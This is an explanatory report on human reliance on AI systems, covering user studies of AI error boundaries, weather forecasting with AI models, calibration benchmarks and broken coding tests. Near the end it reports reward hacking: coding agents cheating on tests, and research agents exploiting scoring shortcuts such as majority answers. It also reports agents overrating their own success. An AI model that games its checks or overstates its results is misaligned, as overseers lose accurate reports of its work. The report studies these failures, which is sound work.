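A user has her own idea of where this boundary is. If she thinks a system fails only on small objects when it really fails only on round ones, she will overrule it on small squares, where it is right, and follow it on large circles, where it is wrong.

### A game with a faulty adviser

Bansal and colleagues used a production-line game to test how people learn an AI's error boundary. Participants decided whether each passing object was defective, with recommendations from an AI adviser called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a button that worked out the answer, which earned nothing. At these rates, accepting pays only if Marvin is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. The researchers decided at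 random which kinds of object were defective, so participants couldn't judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

Twenty-five crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, played each version of the game. On average they improved with practice. In one worker's game, Marvin was wrong whenever the object was a small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to overrule Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. She later learned that Marvin was wrong on the blue ones too, made another mistake on a red one, and only then worked out that the colour didn't matter. She made most of her wrong decisions in roughly the first 45 rounds.

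Workers earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also did worse when the objects had more visible features, because they had more possible rules to consider.

Workers gradually learned the boundary of the failure region if Marvin was always right outside it, even when Marvin was wrong on only 70 or 85 per cent of cases inside it. But they hardly improved when Marvin was wrong on 85 per cent of cases inside the region and 15 per cent outside it, and only about half chose the better action, perhaps partly because they had little to gain. Accepting outside the region was then worth 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed there.

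KataGo's weakness with rings of stones is easy to learn by these standards, because it involves a visible shape and a player can describe it in one sentence. AlphaFold's side-chain errors are more like the version of the game that the workers failed at, because they also occur in residues with high scores and no obvious sign identifies them.

Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which may make learning look easier than it was. The experiment's age matters less, because the researchers chose Marvin's errors themselves and were studying how people learn. As recently as 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* noted that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

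### When an update moves the boundary

A user who has learned where a system fails may have to relearn this when its developers improve it. Suppose an old version gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, all of one kind. A user who knows this checks every case of that kind and corrects all the errors. The new version gets only 60 wrong, but 20 are of the old kind and 40 are of a new one. If she still checks only the old kind, she misses 40 errors. Her accuracy falls from 100 to 96 per cent, even though the system's has risen from 90 to 94.

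Bansal and colleagues describe a companion study from the same year, which found that a more accurate update can hurt a team's performance in this way. The study defined an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the example, compatibility is high, at 860 out of 900 or about 96 per cent, even though the other 4 per cent account for all the new errors.

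Developers can make updates more compatible by adding a penalty during training for mistakes that the old version did not make. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) explains that this usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and tries to reduce the loss by fitting the penalty to each user. For a chess engine, the loss would probably be too large, because players want the strongest engine available and few know the old version's errors well enough to be much worse off when those errors change.

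The harm from an update lasts until the user learns where the system now fails, so it helps if she can see what has changed. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), the experimenters reduced an AI's accuracy at judging a trajectory from 100 to 60 per cent. Participants who received information about the AI's operating conditions understood its limits better, which helped them decide when to agree with it.

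### Teaching people where a system fails

Researchers can find the region where a system fails and teach it to users, instead of leaving users to discover it. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) designed a short course for this in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. Their program first estimates when a person would already rely on the system. It then looks for the example where teaching the person to rely more or less on the system, in that case and similar ones, would remove the most errors. It adds that example to the course and repeats the search.

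In each lesson, the learner tries the example and then sees the right answer and the system's answer. The course adds two contrasting cases and a list of words typical of the group to show how far the lesson applies. The learner then writes a rule in her own words.

The researchers tried this on 150 crowd workers, in three groups of 50, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They had planned to use a leading question-answering model, but its failure regions were too few and too small to teach, so they simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. This is a serious limitation for anyone interested in strong systems.

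After nine lessons, participants answered 15 test questions. The taught group scored 58.2 out of 100 on a measure of how closely their answers matched the right ones. An untaught group scored 57.6, so teaching produced no measurable overall gain. The comparison put the taught group at some disadvantage, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Half of the taught group worked out the right rules, for example that the AI was bad at questions about soccer. They scored 62.8, and the other half scored 53.5. However, people who find the right rule may also be better at answering the questions, so the difference doesn't prove that knowing the rule helped. Even those who wrote down accurate rules often failed to follow them.

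### Writing the rules for them

Because so many learners missed the point of the examples, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had a language model write the rules. Their method has four steps:

1. Researchers record how people answer alone and when they choose to use the AI's answer.
2. A program arranges the cases so that similar ones are close together, then searches for groups where people rely on the AI too much or too little.
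3. A language model describes each group in a sentence. The program looks for cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the model rewrites it. In one example, a description of highways at night gained the detail that there was little traffic.
4. Learners try a case from each group and see whether they and the AI were right. They then read the description, the advice to use or ignore the AI, and the accuracy of people and the AI in that group. At the end they repeat any lessons they got wrong.

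The researchers tested the course on two tasks. In one, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs, with 50 people in each condition and 20 photographs per person. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. Some participants also saw on-screen recommendations about whether to use the AI's answer.

| Who decided | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
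|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no course | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after the course | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Course and on-screen recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| On-screen recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On traffic lights, the course raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for testing several conditions. Participants who took a simpler course without the written descriptions reached 80.4 per cent accuracy. The difference between the two courses could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that training helps than that the written descriptions do.

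The course made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI far outperformed the participants and its explanations already gave them useful warnings. For example, GPT-3.5 sometimes said that a question did not contain enough information to answer. All participants had also seen a card describing the AI's accuracy, so even those who did not take the course knew something about how reliable it was.

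The second task is more relevant to experts who use much stronger systems, and its result is discouraging. But GPT-3.5 still got 27 per cent of the questions wrong. A chess engine's failure regions would be much smaller, and the program that searches for groups might never find them. In the study's tests of that program, a group had to contain at least 1 per cent of all cases.

### Guessing from a few answers

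Most users take no course and have to guess a system's abilities from what they have seen it do. This works fairly well with people, since someone who can solve university physics problems can usually do arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the guesses people make about language models, whose abilities can be much more uneven.

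In one study, researchers asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs more likely to have an effect, and collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. They could partly predict from the text of the questions when people would change their estimates, so people seem to generalise in consistent ways.

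Vafa and colleagues use an example to show how a better model can serve its users worse. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly but no other questions. Another also answers every question on multivariable calculus, but none on single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user of the first model soon gives it only arithmetic, while a user of the second sees it solve hard calculus problems and gives it all her mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong.

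Suppose each user has 100 questions of each kind, and a right answer gains 1 point while a wrong answer loses *c* points. The first model scores 100. The second gets 200 answers right and 100 wrong, so it scores 200 − 100*c*. This is higher than the first model's score if *c* is below 1, but lower if *c* is above 1, even though the second model can answer everything the first can.

The survey results follow this pattern. Larger models did better on the questions people would have given them when the stakes were low, but the largest models could do worse when the stakes were high, because people became overconfident after seeing a little of what those models could do. The models included GPT-4, now several generations old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models. Such overconfidence could still matter wherever a model solves hard problems and fails on easier, related ones. However,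 participants saw only one answer before revising their estimate, and a professional who uses a system every day has far more evidence.

Narrow systems can mislead people in the same way. Kelly et al. (2023) point out that an AI can have blind spots even when its overall performance matches or exceeds a person's, as the Go program KataGo did with rings of stones.

### Waiting for a rare failure

Marvin failed often enough for workers to learn from its failures in one sitting. If a system instead fails once in 1,000 cases and a user sees 20 cases a day, she will wait 50 working days on average for the first failure. She has a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing none in that time, and would need about 150 working days to be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one.

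The user also has to find out that the system was wrong. A forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a biologist may never determine the actual structure of a protein whose predicted structure she used. If the user learns the outcome of only one case in ten, her average wait for a failure she can recognise rises to 500 working days, or about two years.

One failure is rarely enough to reveal a pattern. Suppose each case has 20 features that have nothing to do with the failures, and each feature is present in half of all cases. Any two failures will match on about ten of these features by chance, and the user could mistake any of the ten for the cause, as the worker in the game did with the colour red. With five failures, only about one feature will match across all of them by chance. The table shows how long it takes to collect five failures.

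| Who is looking | First recognised failure | Fifth |
|---|---|---|
| One user who learns every outcome | 50 days | 250 days |
| One user who learns one outcome in ten | 500 days | 2,500 days |
| 100 users who share what they find and learn one outcome in ten | 5 days | 25 days |

A single user in the second row would need ten years to see five failures, and the developers would have replaced the system many times by then. When failures are rare, personal experience is therefore mostly useless for learning where the system fails, however skilled the user is.

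### Lists, searches and flags

The last row of the table supports keeping a shared list of failures. Each entry should record the version of the system, because an update may have fixed the problem or moved it. Entries are also more useful if they describe a sign the user can see before she knows the answer. For example, "it misjudges groups of stones that form a ring" helps her decide which positions to check, while "it sometimes misjudges difficult positions" is too vague to help.

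Developers can share what they learn from their own tests. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that they give users short descriptions of how a system performs on particular groups of cases. But users can remember only so many descriptions. Half of the learners in the 2021 experiment drew the wrong lessons from only nine examples, and a professional with 200 descriptions to remember would probably do no better.

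Testers can also look for failures instead of waiting for them. Suppose all the failures come from one kind of case, which makes up one case in 500, and the system fails on half of them. An ordinary user who sees 20 cases a day would need 500 days, or 10,000 cases, to see 20 of this kind. A tester who suspected it could put together 20 such cases at once and expect about ten failures, with about a one-in-a-million chance of finding none. If nobody suspects it, an automated search like the one that exposed KataGo's weakness may still find it.

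Once somebody has identified a failure region, a program can flag the cases that fall in it so that the user doesn't have to look for them. Suppose the program flags 90 per cent of the cases in the region above and wrongly flags 1 per cent of all others. In 10,000 cases it would raise about 118 flags. Of these, 18 would be for cases in the region, and the system would have failed in nine of them. A user who checked every flagged case would do about 13 checks for each failure she caught. This would be light work, since she would see a flag only about every four days. If she instead overruled the system on every flagged case, she would reject a right answer 109 times out of 118.

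The on-screen recommendations in the 2023 experiment were a kind of automatic flag that told people whether to use the AI's answer. They did not significantly help on either task. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by about five points when people saw the recommendations without taking the course, although that could be chance, and each answer took about six seconds longer. A flag can instead just prompt users to check the answer and leave the decision to them, and strong chess players benefited a good deal from warnings of that kind. Users may also come to treat unflagged cases as safe, even though the program has only ruled out already known failures.

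### From crowd workers to experts

An expert has some advantages over the people in these experiments. A Go professional sees a ring at a glance where a beginner sees dozens of separate stones, so a rule that would be complicated for the beginner is simple for her. She can also suggest reasons for a failure, which helps her decide which features failures share only by coincidence. Marvin's mistakes had no reason behind them, so this kind of knowledge would not have helped in the game.

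An expert's knowledge helps less if the system's errors depend on something she doesn't look at. Bansal and colleagues point out that cases which differ for the system may look identical to a person, in which case its failures will seem random. For example, if AlphaFold's errors on some family of proteins came from the set of related sequences it used, a biologist who examined only the predicted structures would find no pattern in the errors.

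Experts are also harder to teach with these methods, because the program needs data on where the learner makes mistakes. In a simulation from the 2021 paper, taught learners fell 6.4 percentage points short of the best possible accuracy when the program had this data and 13.5 points short when it did not. Untaught learners fell 16.7 points short. Researchers can collect a crowd worker's answers in an afternoon, but few leading biologists or grandmasters would work through hundreds of cases without their usual tools to provide the same data.

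Mozannar and colleagues cite a study that asked 21 pathologists what they wanted to know about an AI before working with it. Their answers can help developers decide what to include in a course. To test such a course, researchers could teach half of a group of professional Go players about an unfamiliar weakness in a program, then ask all of them to review games in which the weakness appears only a few times. The researchers would measure how many of those positions the taught players checked, and how often they overruled the program when it was right.

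## How weather forecasters came to use AI models

Weather forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right, so they can judge an AI model by its record even though few of them can follow how it works. The main European and American weather services began issuing forecasts from AI models in 2025, so this record is still short.

### Two ways to make a forecast

A physics-based model starts from the present state of the atmosphere and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture will move, which takes hours on a supercomputer. An AI model also starts from the present state, but it uses patterns learned from decades of past weather to predict what comes next, which takes minutes. Forecasters usually run either kind many times with small variations, and call the set of runs an ensemble. If a hurricane makes landfall in Florida in 30 of 50 runs, the ensemble gives that outcome a 60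 per cent chance.

AI models still depend on physics-based ones. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) explain that most AI models start from a snapshot made by combining the latest observations with a physics-based model. Physics-based models also helped produce the historical data on which the AI models train.

### The scores

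The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model, IFS. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS predicts most variables better than IFS, with errors 5 to 15 per cent lower in the medium range. The US weather agency, NOAA, also routinely scores its AI model against its physics-based one and publishes the results. It found that the AI model predicted large-scale pressure patterns significantly better (NOAA, 2026).

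The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) checks every forecast against the storm's actual path and strength. The table gives the average errors in the predicted position of Atlantic storms in 2025, from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). NHC forecasters issue the official forecast after looking at the models.

| Error in nautical miles | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
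|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's AI model | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| HCCA, a weighted combination of models | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 162.4 |
| ECMWF's physics-based model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| GFS, the main US physics-based model | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 135 | 103 | 59 |

DeepMind's forecast error was 16 per cent smaller than that of the official forecast at two days and 18 per cent smaller at three. In the eastern Pacific, it was 22 per cent smaller at five days. The forecasters matched DeepMind on wind speed in the Atlantic and did better in the Pacific.

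NHC forecasters had begun using DeepMind's forecasts that June, so the Atlantic track scores resemble the experiments in which people with AI did worse than the AI alone. But the forecasters had little reason to defer to a model in its first season. The scores also cover few storms, because the NHC issues a forecast every six hours and one storm can produce many. The 59 five-day forecasts came from about 11 storms at most, so one unusual storm could change the average considerably.

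Official scores for 2026 will probably appear next spring. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives unofficial scores up to 6 September, calculated by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. DeepMind again had the best track forecasts, with five-day errors up to 30 per cent smaller than those of the official forecasts. HCCA had the best wind speed forecasts.

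Wallace Hogsett, the NHC's science and operations officer, nevertheless says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. Over 2023–25, the official Atlantic track forecasts were better than those of each model that ran in all three seasons, but in 2025 they were not better than DeepMind's.

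### How forecasters decide what to use

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service for *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*. At least half considered it essential to know how a model had scored, how it compared with other models and how it tended to fail. One described building a mental catalogue of which model does best in which kind of weather. Another had a favourite model and adjusted its forecasts for its known weaknesses.

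The forecasters disagreed about how well they needed to understand a model. One would "latch on" to anything that performed well, without knowing what was in it. Another distrusted black boxes and didn't believe in a model until they had tried it a couple of times. Trying a model this way may reveal a problem with how it handles local weather, but a couple of good forecasts are very weak evidence about how often it fails.

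*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) added 13 interviews. Some forecasters worried that AI would replace them, but describing a product as AI didn't lower their opinion of it. These studies record what forecasters said about prototypes for predicting hail, thunderstorms and fog, not what they did on shift.

The NHC gave DeepMind's model more influence as evidence accumulated. *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* (Norcross, 2026) reports that Google first let meteorologists run it on past storms. In 2025, NHC forecasters consulted it alongside older models. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the NHC added it in 2026 to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models into one forecast.

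By October 2025 the forecasters trusted the model enough to act on it in a dangerous case. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that the model made them more confident that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly. For the first time, they predicted that a hurricane still in Category 1 would reach Category 5, the highest category. Melissa struck Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane. Hogsett was cautious about this success because he thinks performance over a whole season matters more than one storm.

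Forecasters remain uneasy about relying on a model's track record alone. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher quoted in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), says that "we like to know why you're getting the right answer". If forecasters don't know why a model was right, they have a harder time telling whether the next storm resembles the ones it got right.

### Combining models

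With a consensus aid, forecasters don't have to decide afresh for every storm which model to overrule. HCCA weights its component models by their past performance and corrects their known biases. Suppose one model's position is typically off by 40 miles and another's by 60, and their errors are independent. A plain average of the two positions is typically off by

√(40² + 60²) / 2 ≈ 36 miles.

Giving the better model about 70 per cent of the weight reduces this to 33 miles. The worse model improves the forecast because its errors partly cancel those of the better one. If the two usually erred in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.8, the plain average would be off by about 48 miles, and forecasters would do better to use the better model alone. Hogsett says that AI and physics-based models make different types of error, which is a good reason to combine them.

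Forecasters also adjust a model's output to keep the forecast steady, which average error doesn't measure. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth from one run to the next, but officials planning an evacuation need a forecast that changes gradually. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to provide one. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track error overall, but its early forecasts jumped around. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. A forecaster who moves only part of the way towards the latest run may be waiting to see whether the change lasts, even if she appears to trust the model too little.

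### Rare and extreme weather

One of the hardest problems for hurricane forecasters is rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (about 55 km/h) in 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues report that when storms rapidly intensified in 2023–25, the official forecasts had predicted it more often than the models had. The official forecasts also scored better on a measure that penalises misses and false alarms equally. This is some of the best evidence that experts improve forecasts in difficult cases, but DeepMind's model ran in only one of those seasons, so the comparison doesn't show that forecasters outperform it.

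AI models may do badly on extreme weather because they learn from past weather, which contains few extremes. Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing the strongest cyclones from a model's training data and checking whether it could still forecast such storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites this work among the evaluations that found substantial shortcomings and raised concerns that AI models succeed only in conditions well represented in their training data.

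Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared AI and physics-based models on record-breaking temperatures and winds around the world. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, especially for heat. Wessel and colleagues argue that this comparison was unfair because the two kinds of model were making different kinds of forecast.

Most of the AI models in such comparisons give a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, so they learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a town's record is 40°C and tomorrow will reach either 34°C or 42°C, with equal probability. The AI model predicts 38°C and so never forecasts a record. A single run of a physics-based model predicts one of the two outcomes. If it predicts 42°C half the time, it will forecast half of the records, but also a record on half of the days that reach only 34°C.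 A study of only the days when a record fell will miss those false alarms. The best forecast is a 50 per cent chance of a record, which neither model gives.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which do give probabilities. They tested two of Google DeepMind's AI models, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, on heat over land in 2022. They defined a record as any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day. The last column shows the number of records that occurred divided by the number the forecasts implied, so 1 is ideal.

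| Ensemble | Records hotter than every run | Actual records ÷ forecast records |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF physics-based, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 0.95 |

The uncorrected physics-based ensemble entirely missed about two in five records. A standard statistical correction fixed most of those misses but made the ensemble predict too many records. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if there was a record, 0 if not). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 beat the uncorrected ensemble by 24 per cent on this score, while the corrected ensemble beat it by 14 per cent.

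These results are strong evidence that newer AI models have overcome the earlier weakness on heat, at least by this definition of a record. But the definition includes unusually warm January days, which are still cooler than many July days in the models' training data, so predicting them doesn't require going beyond that data. The study also covers only one year and doesn't test cold or wind.

In tests by Chalumeau and colleagues on 41 tropical cyclones from 2025, WeatherNext 2 predicted the positions of about 90 per cent of them better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. But it tended to underestimate their peak winds at short and intermediate range, and the physics-based ensemble was closer. One likely reason is that the historical dataset used for most of its training also understates cyclone winds.

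ECMWF's AI model had a more severe version of this problem. According to Local 10, it predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than assuming typical behaviour for the time and place. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the previous season. So far the correction applies only to single forecasts, not to the ensembles that forecasters prefer. Forecasters can easily allow for a weakness like this because they know in advance whether they are predicting a track or a wind speed. ECMWF slides show that it also keeps a page of known problems with its AI forecasts, which have included false snowfall.

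Some situations in which AI models do worse are harder to recognise beforehand. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly. To switch to a physics-based model for those storms, a forecaster would first have to know that they were going to turn.

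### Paying for a second opinion

Forecasters have the least evidence about how AI models perform in the storms where mistakes do the most harm. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, the second-highest total on record. Even at that rate, it would take ten years to observe 30 of them, which is still too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. Developers will have replaced a model long before then. Google was already running an experimental WeatherNext 3 ensemble in September 2026. Meteorologists can test a new model on old storms, but the test is fair only if the model was not trained on them.

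One reply is that forecasters still have physics-based models to consult. These use equations to calculate what the atmosphere will do, so they don't rely on examples of similar storms. When their forecasts differ from an AI model's, a forecaster has a reason to look more closely and to tell the public that the outcome is uncertain. Physics-based models can be useful for this even if they are less accurate than the AI model, as long as they make different mistakes. But the average error of GFS, one of these models, was 362 nautical miles at five days in 2025, which suggests that many disagreements will be false alarms.

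Physics-based models also require a lot of computing. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that the US agency's AI model uses up to 99.7 per cent less computing than its traditional counterpart. At that ratio, one physics-based forecast uses as much computing as about 330 AI forecasts. ECMWF aims to combine the two approaches, not to replace physics-based modelling, according to its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026), and it upgraded both of its systems in 2026.

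For now, weather services also need physics-based modelling to provide the AI models' starting conditions. This need protects funding for physics-based modelling, but perhaps not for long, because researchers are developing AI models that forecast directly from observations. If those succeed, a weather service would have to justify running a physics-based model mainly as a second opinion. Routine scores would make this look like poor value, because they average over thousands of ordinary days on which the AI model is usually better. The second opinion matters most on a few days that barely affect the average.

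## Whether these conditions hold for general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions, write code and draft research papers. Many also work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Experts now give them work that no narrow system could do, but have less evidence for judging how much to trust them than a forecaster has for a weather model.

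In the fields discussed so far, people had good reason to rely on a system when they could check its output easily and reliably, when someone had tested its confidence scores against outcomes, or when they got quick feedback. It also helped if the task changed little over time and the system had no incentive to mislead its users, though no field had all five advantages.

| System | Cheap check | Tested confidence score | Quick feedback | Stable task | No reason to mislead |
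|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go programs | Only for forced sequences | Partly; very wrong on rings in Go | Sometimes, from an opponent | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaFold | No, experiments take weeks or months | Yes, for ordinary proteins | Rarely | Yes, except for altered proteins | Yes |
| AI prover with Lean | Yes, once someone has read the statement | Not needed | Yes | Yes | No, it may exploit a bug |
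| Weather models | Not before the event | Yes, for ensembles | Yes, within days | Mostly | Yes |
| Coding agents | Tests, if they are sound | Overconfident so far | Only for obvious faults | No | No, some cheat on tests |
| Research agents | No, expert review takes days | Little evidence | Rarely | No | Not established |

### A benchmark with faulty tests

Code can be hard to check even though a computer can run it. SWE-bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, takes programming tasks from the history of real software projects. A model receives a description of a task and writes code, which must pass tests the model can't see. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for an older benchmark. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation because an audit had found that about 30 per cent of the tasks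 were broken.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, which resulted in 200 tasks being judged broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and this second review found 249 broken tasks.

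Some tests were too strict and others too weak. Suppose a task asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. If the hidden test calls the function by a name that isn't in the task description, correct code under any other name will fail. If the test uses only a list without duplicates, a function that returns the list unchanged will pass.

The best model passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If only 70 per cent were sound, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes were probably incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted, and others may have been lucky guesses about requirements missing from the task description. The overall score doesn't show how many passes were of each kind.

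A software team may do better with tests it writes for its own work. OpenAI points out that the benchmark's tests came from projects where people had discussed each change at length, so the written descriptions were often incomplete. But many developers relied on the benchmark before the audit, so a faulty check can go unnoticed for months even when experts use it constantly.

### Confident about the wrong answers

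For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and had each model give a probability that its answers were right. The researchers kept the questions private so that no model could have trained on them. Some questions were almost impossible to answer, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day.

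The study used the Brier score, on which lower is better. Guessing among four answers and always reporting 25 per cent confidence gives an average score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer's 0.105.

However, the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence estimates. Gemini answered 82.7 per cent of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by reporting 82.7 per cent confidence every time. The volunteer answered 70.5 per cent correctly and would have scored 0.208 by always reporting 70.5 per cent. Relative to these baselines, the volunteer's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than Gemini's did. This result comes from only one person, who had internet access and a minute per question.

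Models are much worse at judging long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had agents attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Another agent using the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct. The last column shows how often a correct solution received a higher estimate than an incorrect one; random guessing would score 50 per cent.

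| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Correct solution rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The benchmark's faults can't fully explain the gap between estimates and results. Even if 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and the tests had wrongly rejected a correct solution to each, the true success rates would be 65, 52 and 57 per cent, still lower than the estimates, although Claude's would be close.

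Overconfidence alone is easy to correct. On these tasks, a standard statistical adjustment reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But because the model's estimates barely distinguished successes from failures, the adjusted score would give most tasks about a 35 per cent chance of success. A user would know roughly how many solutions were likely to fail, but not which ones to check.

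Asking several models didn't help either. When the three models estimated their chances before starting, they all made the same prediction of success or failure on 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. When the researchers told the reviewing agents to look for bugs, the models agreed less often, but 38 per cent of their shared predictions were right.

Better confidence scores may be possible. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration four- to sevenfold. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce, describes a method that estimates an agent's chance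 of success from its whole sequence of actions. The method beat existing ones on eight benchmarks. Users of commercial models usually can't see the internal activity, so developers would have to provide any scores based on it.

### Too little time to build a record

Suppose a company's agent completes five long tasks a week for 12 weeks without a mistake. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. If the 60 tasks were spread evenly over six kinds of work, the upper bound for each kind would be about 26 per cent. By then the developer may have released a new model, and the company would have to start testing again.

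Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date, while a measured capability lasts because later models add to it. This is reasonable for a model's best performance but less so for its reliability, since an update can introduce new errors even when it raises average accuracy, as the experiments on updates showed.

Rapid change can also lead people to rely on AI too little. Understanding AI reports that experienced forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that another of the Millennium problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, would be solved by the end of 2026. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050, but it came in November 2026. A mathematician who used such forecasts to decide what to delegate would have overlooked much of what the models could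 do.

Feedback is also slow unless users check the work themselves. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46 per cent of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

### Making more work checkable

One proposal is to change the work so that a machine can check more of it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents can already do research on problems where a program can score the results. They think the main bottleneck in AI safety research is now designing good evaluations.

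Formally verified software is the strongest evidence for this approach. A programmer specifies what a program must do for every possible input, and a proof assistant checks a proof that the program does it. Users can then trust the program without reading its code or knowing who wrote it. Such proofs used to take experts years, but AI agents can now write very long ones. If the check is sound, it also protects users from a careless or dishonest agent.

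Wen and colleagues' own results show how much agents can achieve with an automatic score. They asked nine Claude agents to find ways to train a strong language model using only a weaker model's answers. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

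But the agents also exploited weaknesses in the tests. On maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they could score well without solving the intended problem. On coding problems, they worked out which model had probably written each solution and which models were usually right. The researchers had already tried to remove such shortcuts.

They used a dataset of chat responses for the main experiment because it was harder to exploit. The best method from that experiment also worked on the maths and coding data. However, when they tried another top method on a production version of Claude, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly.

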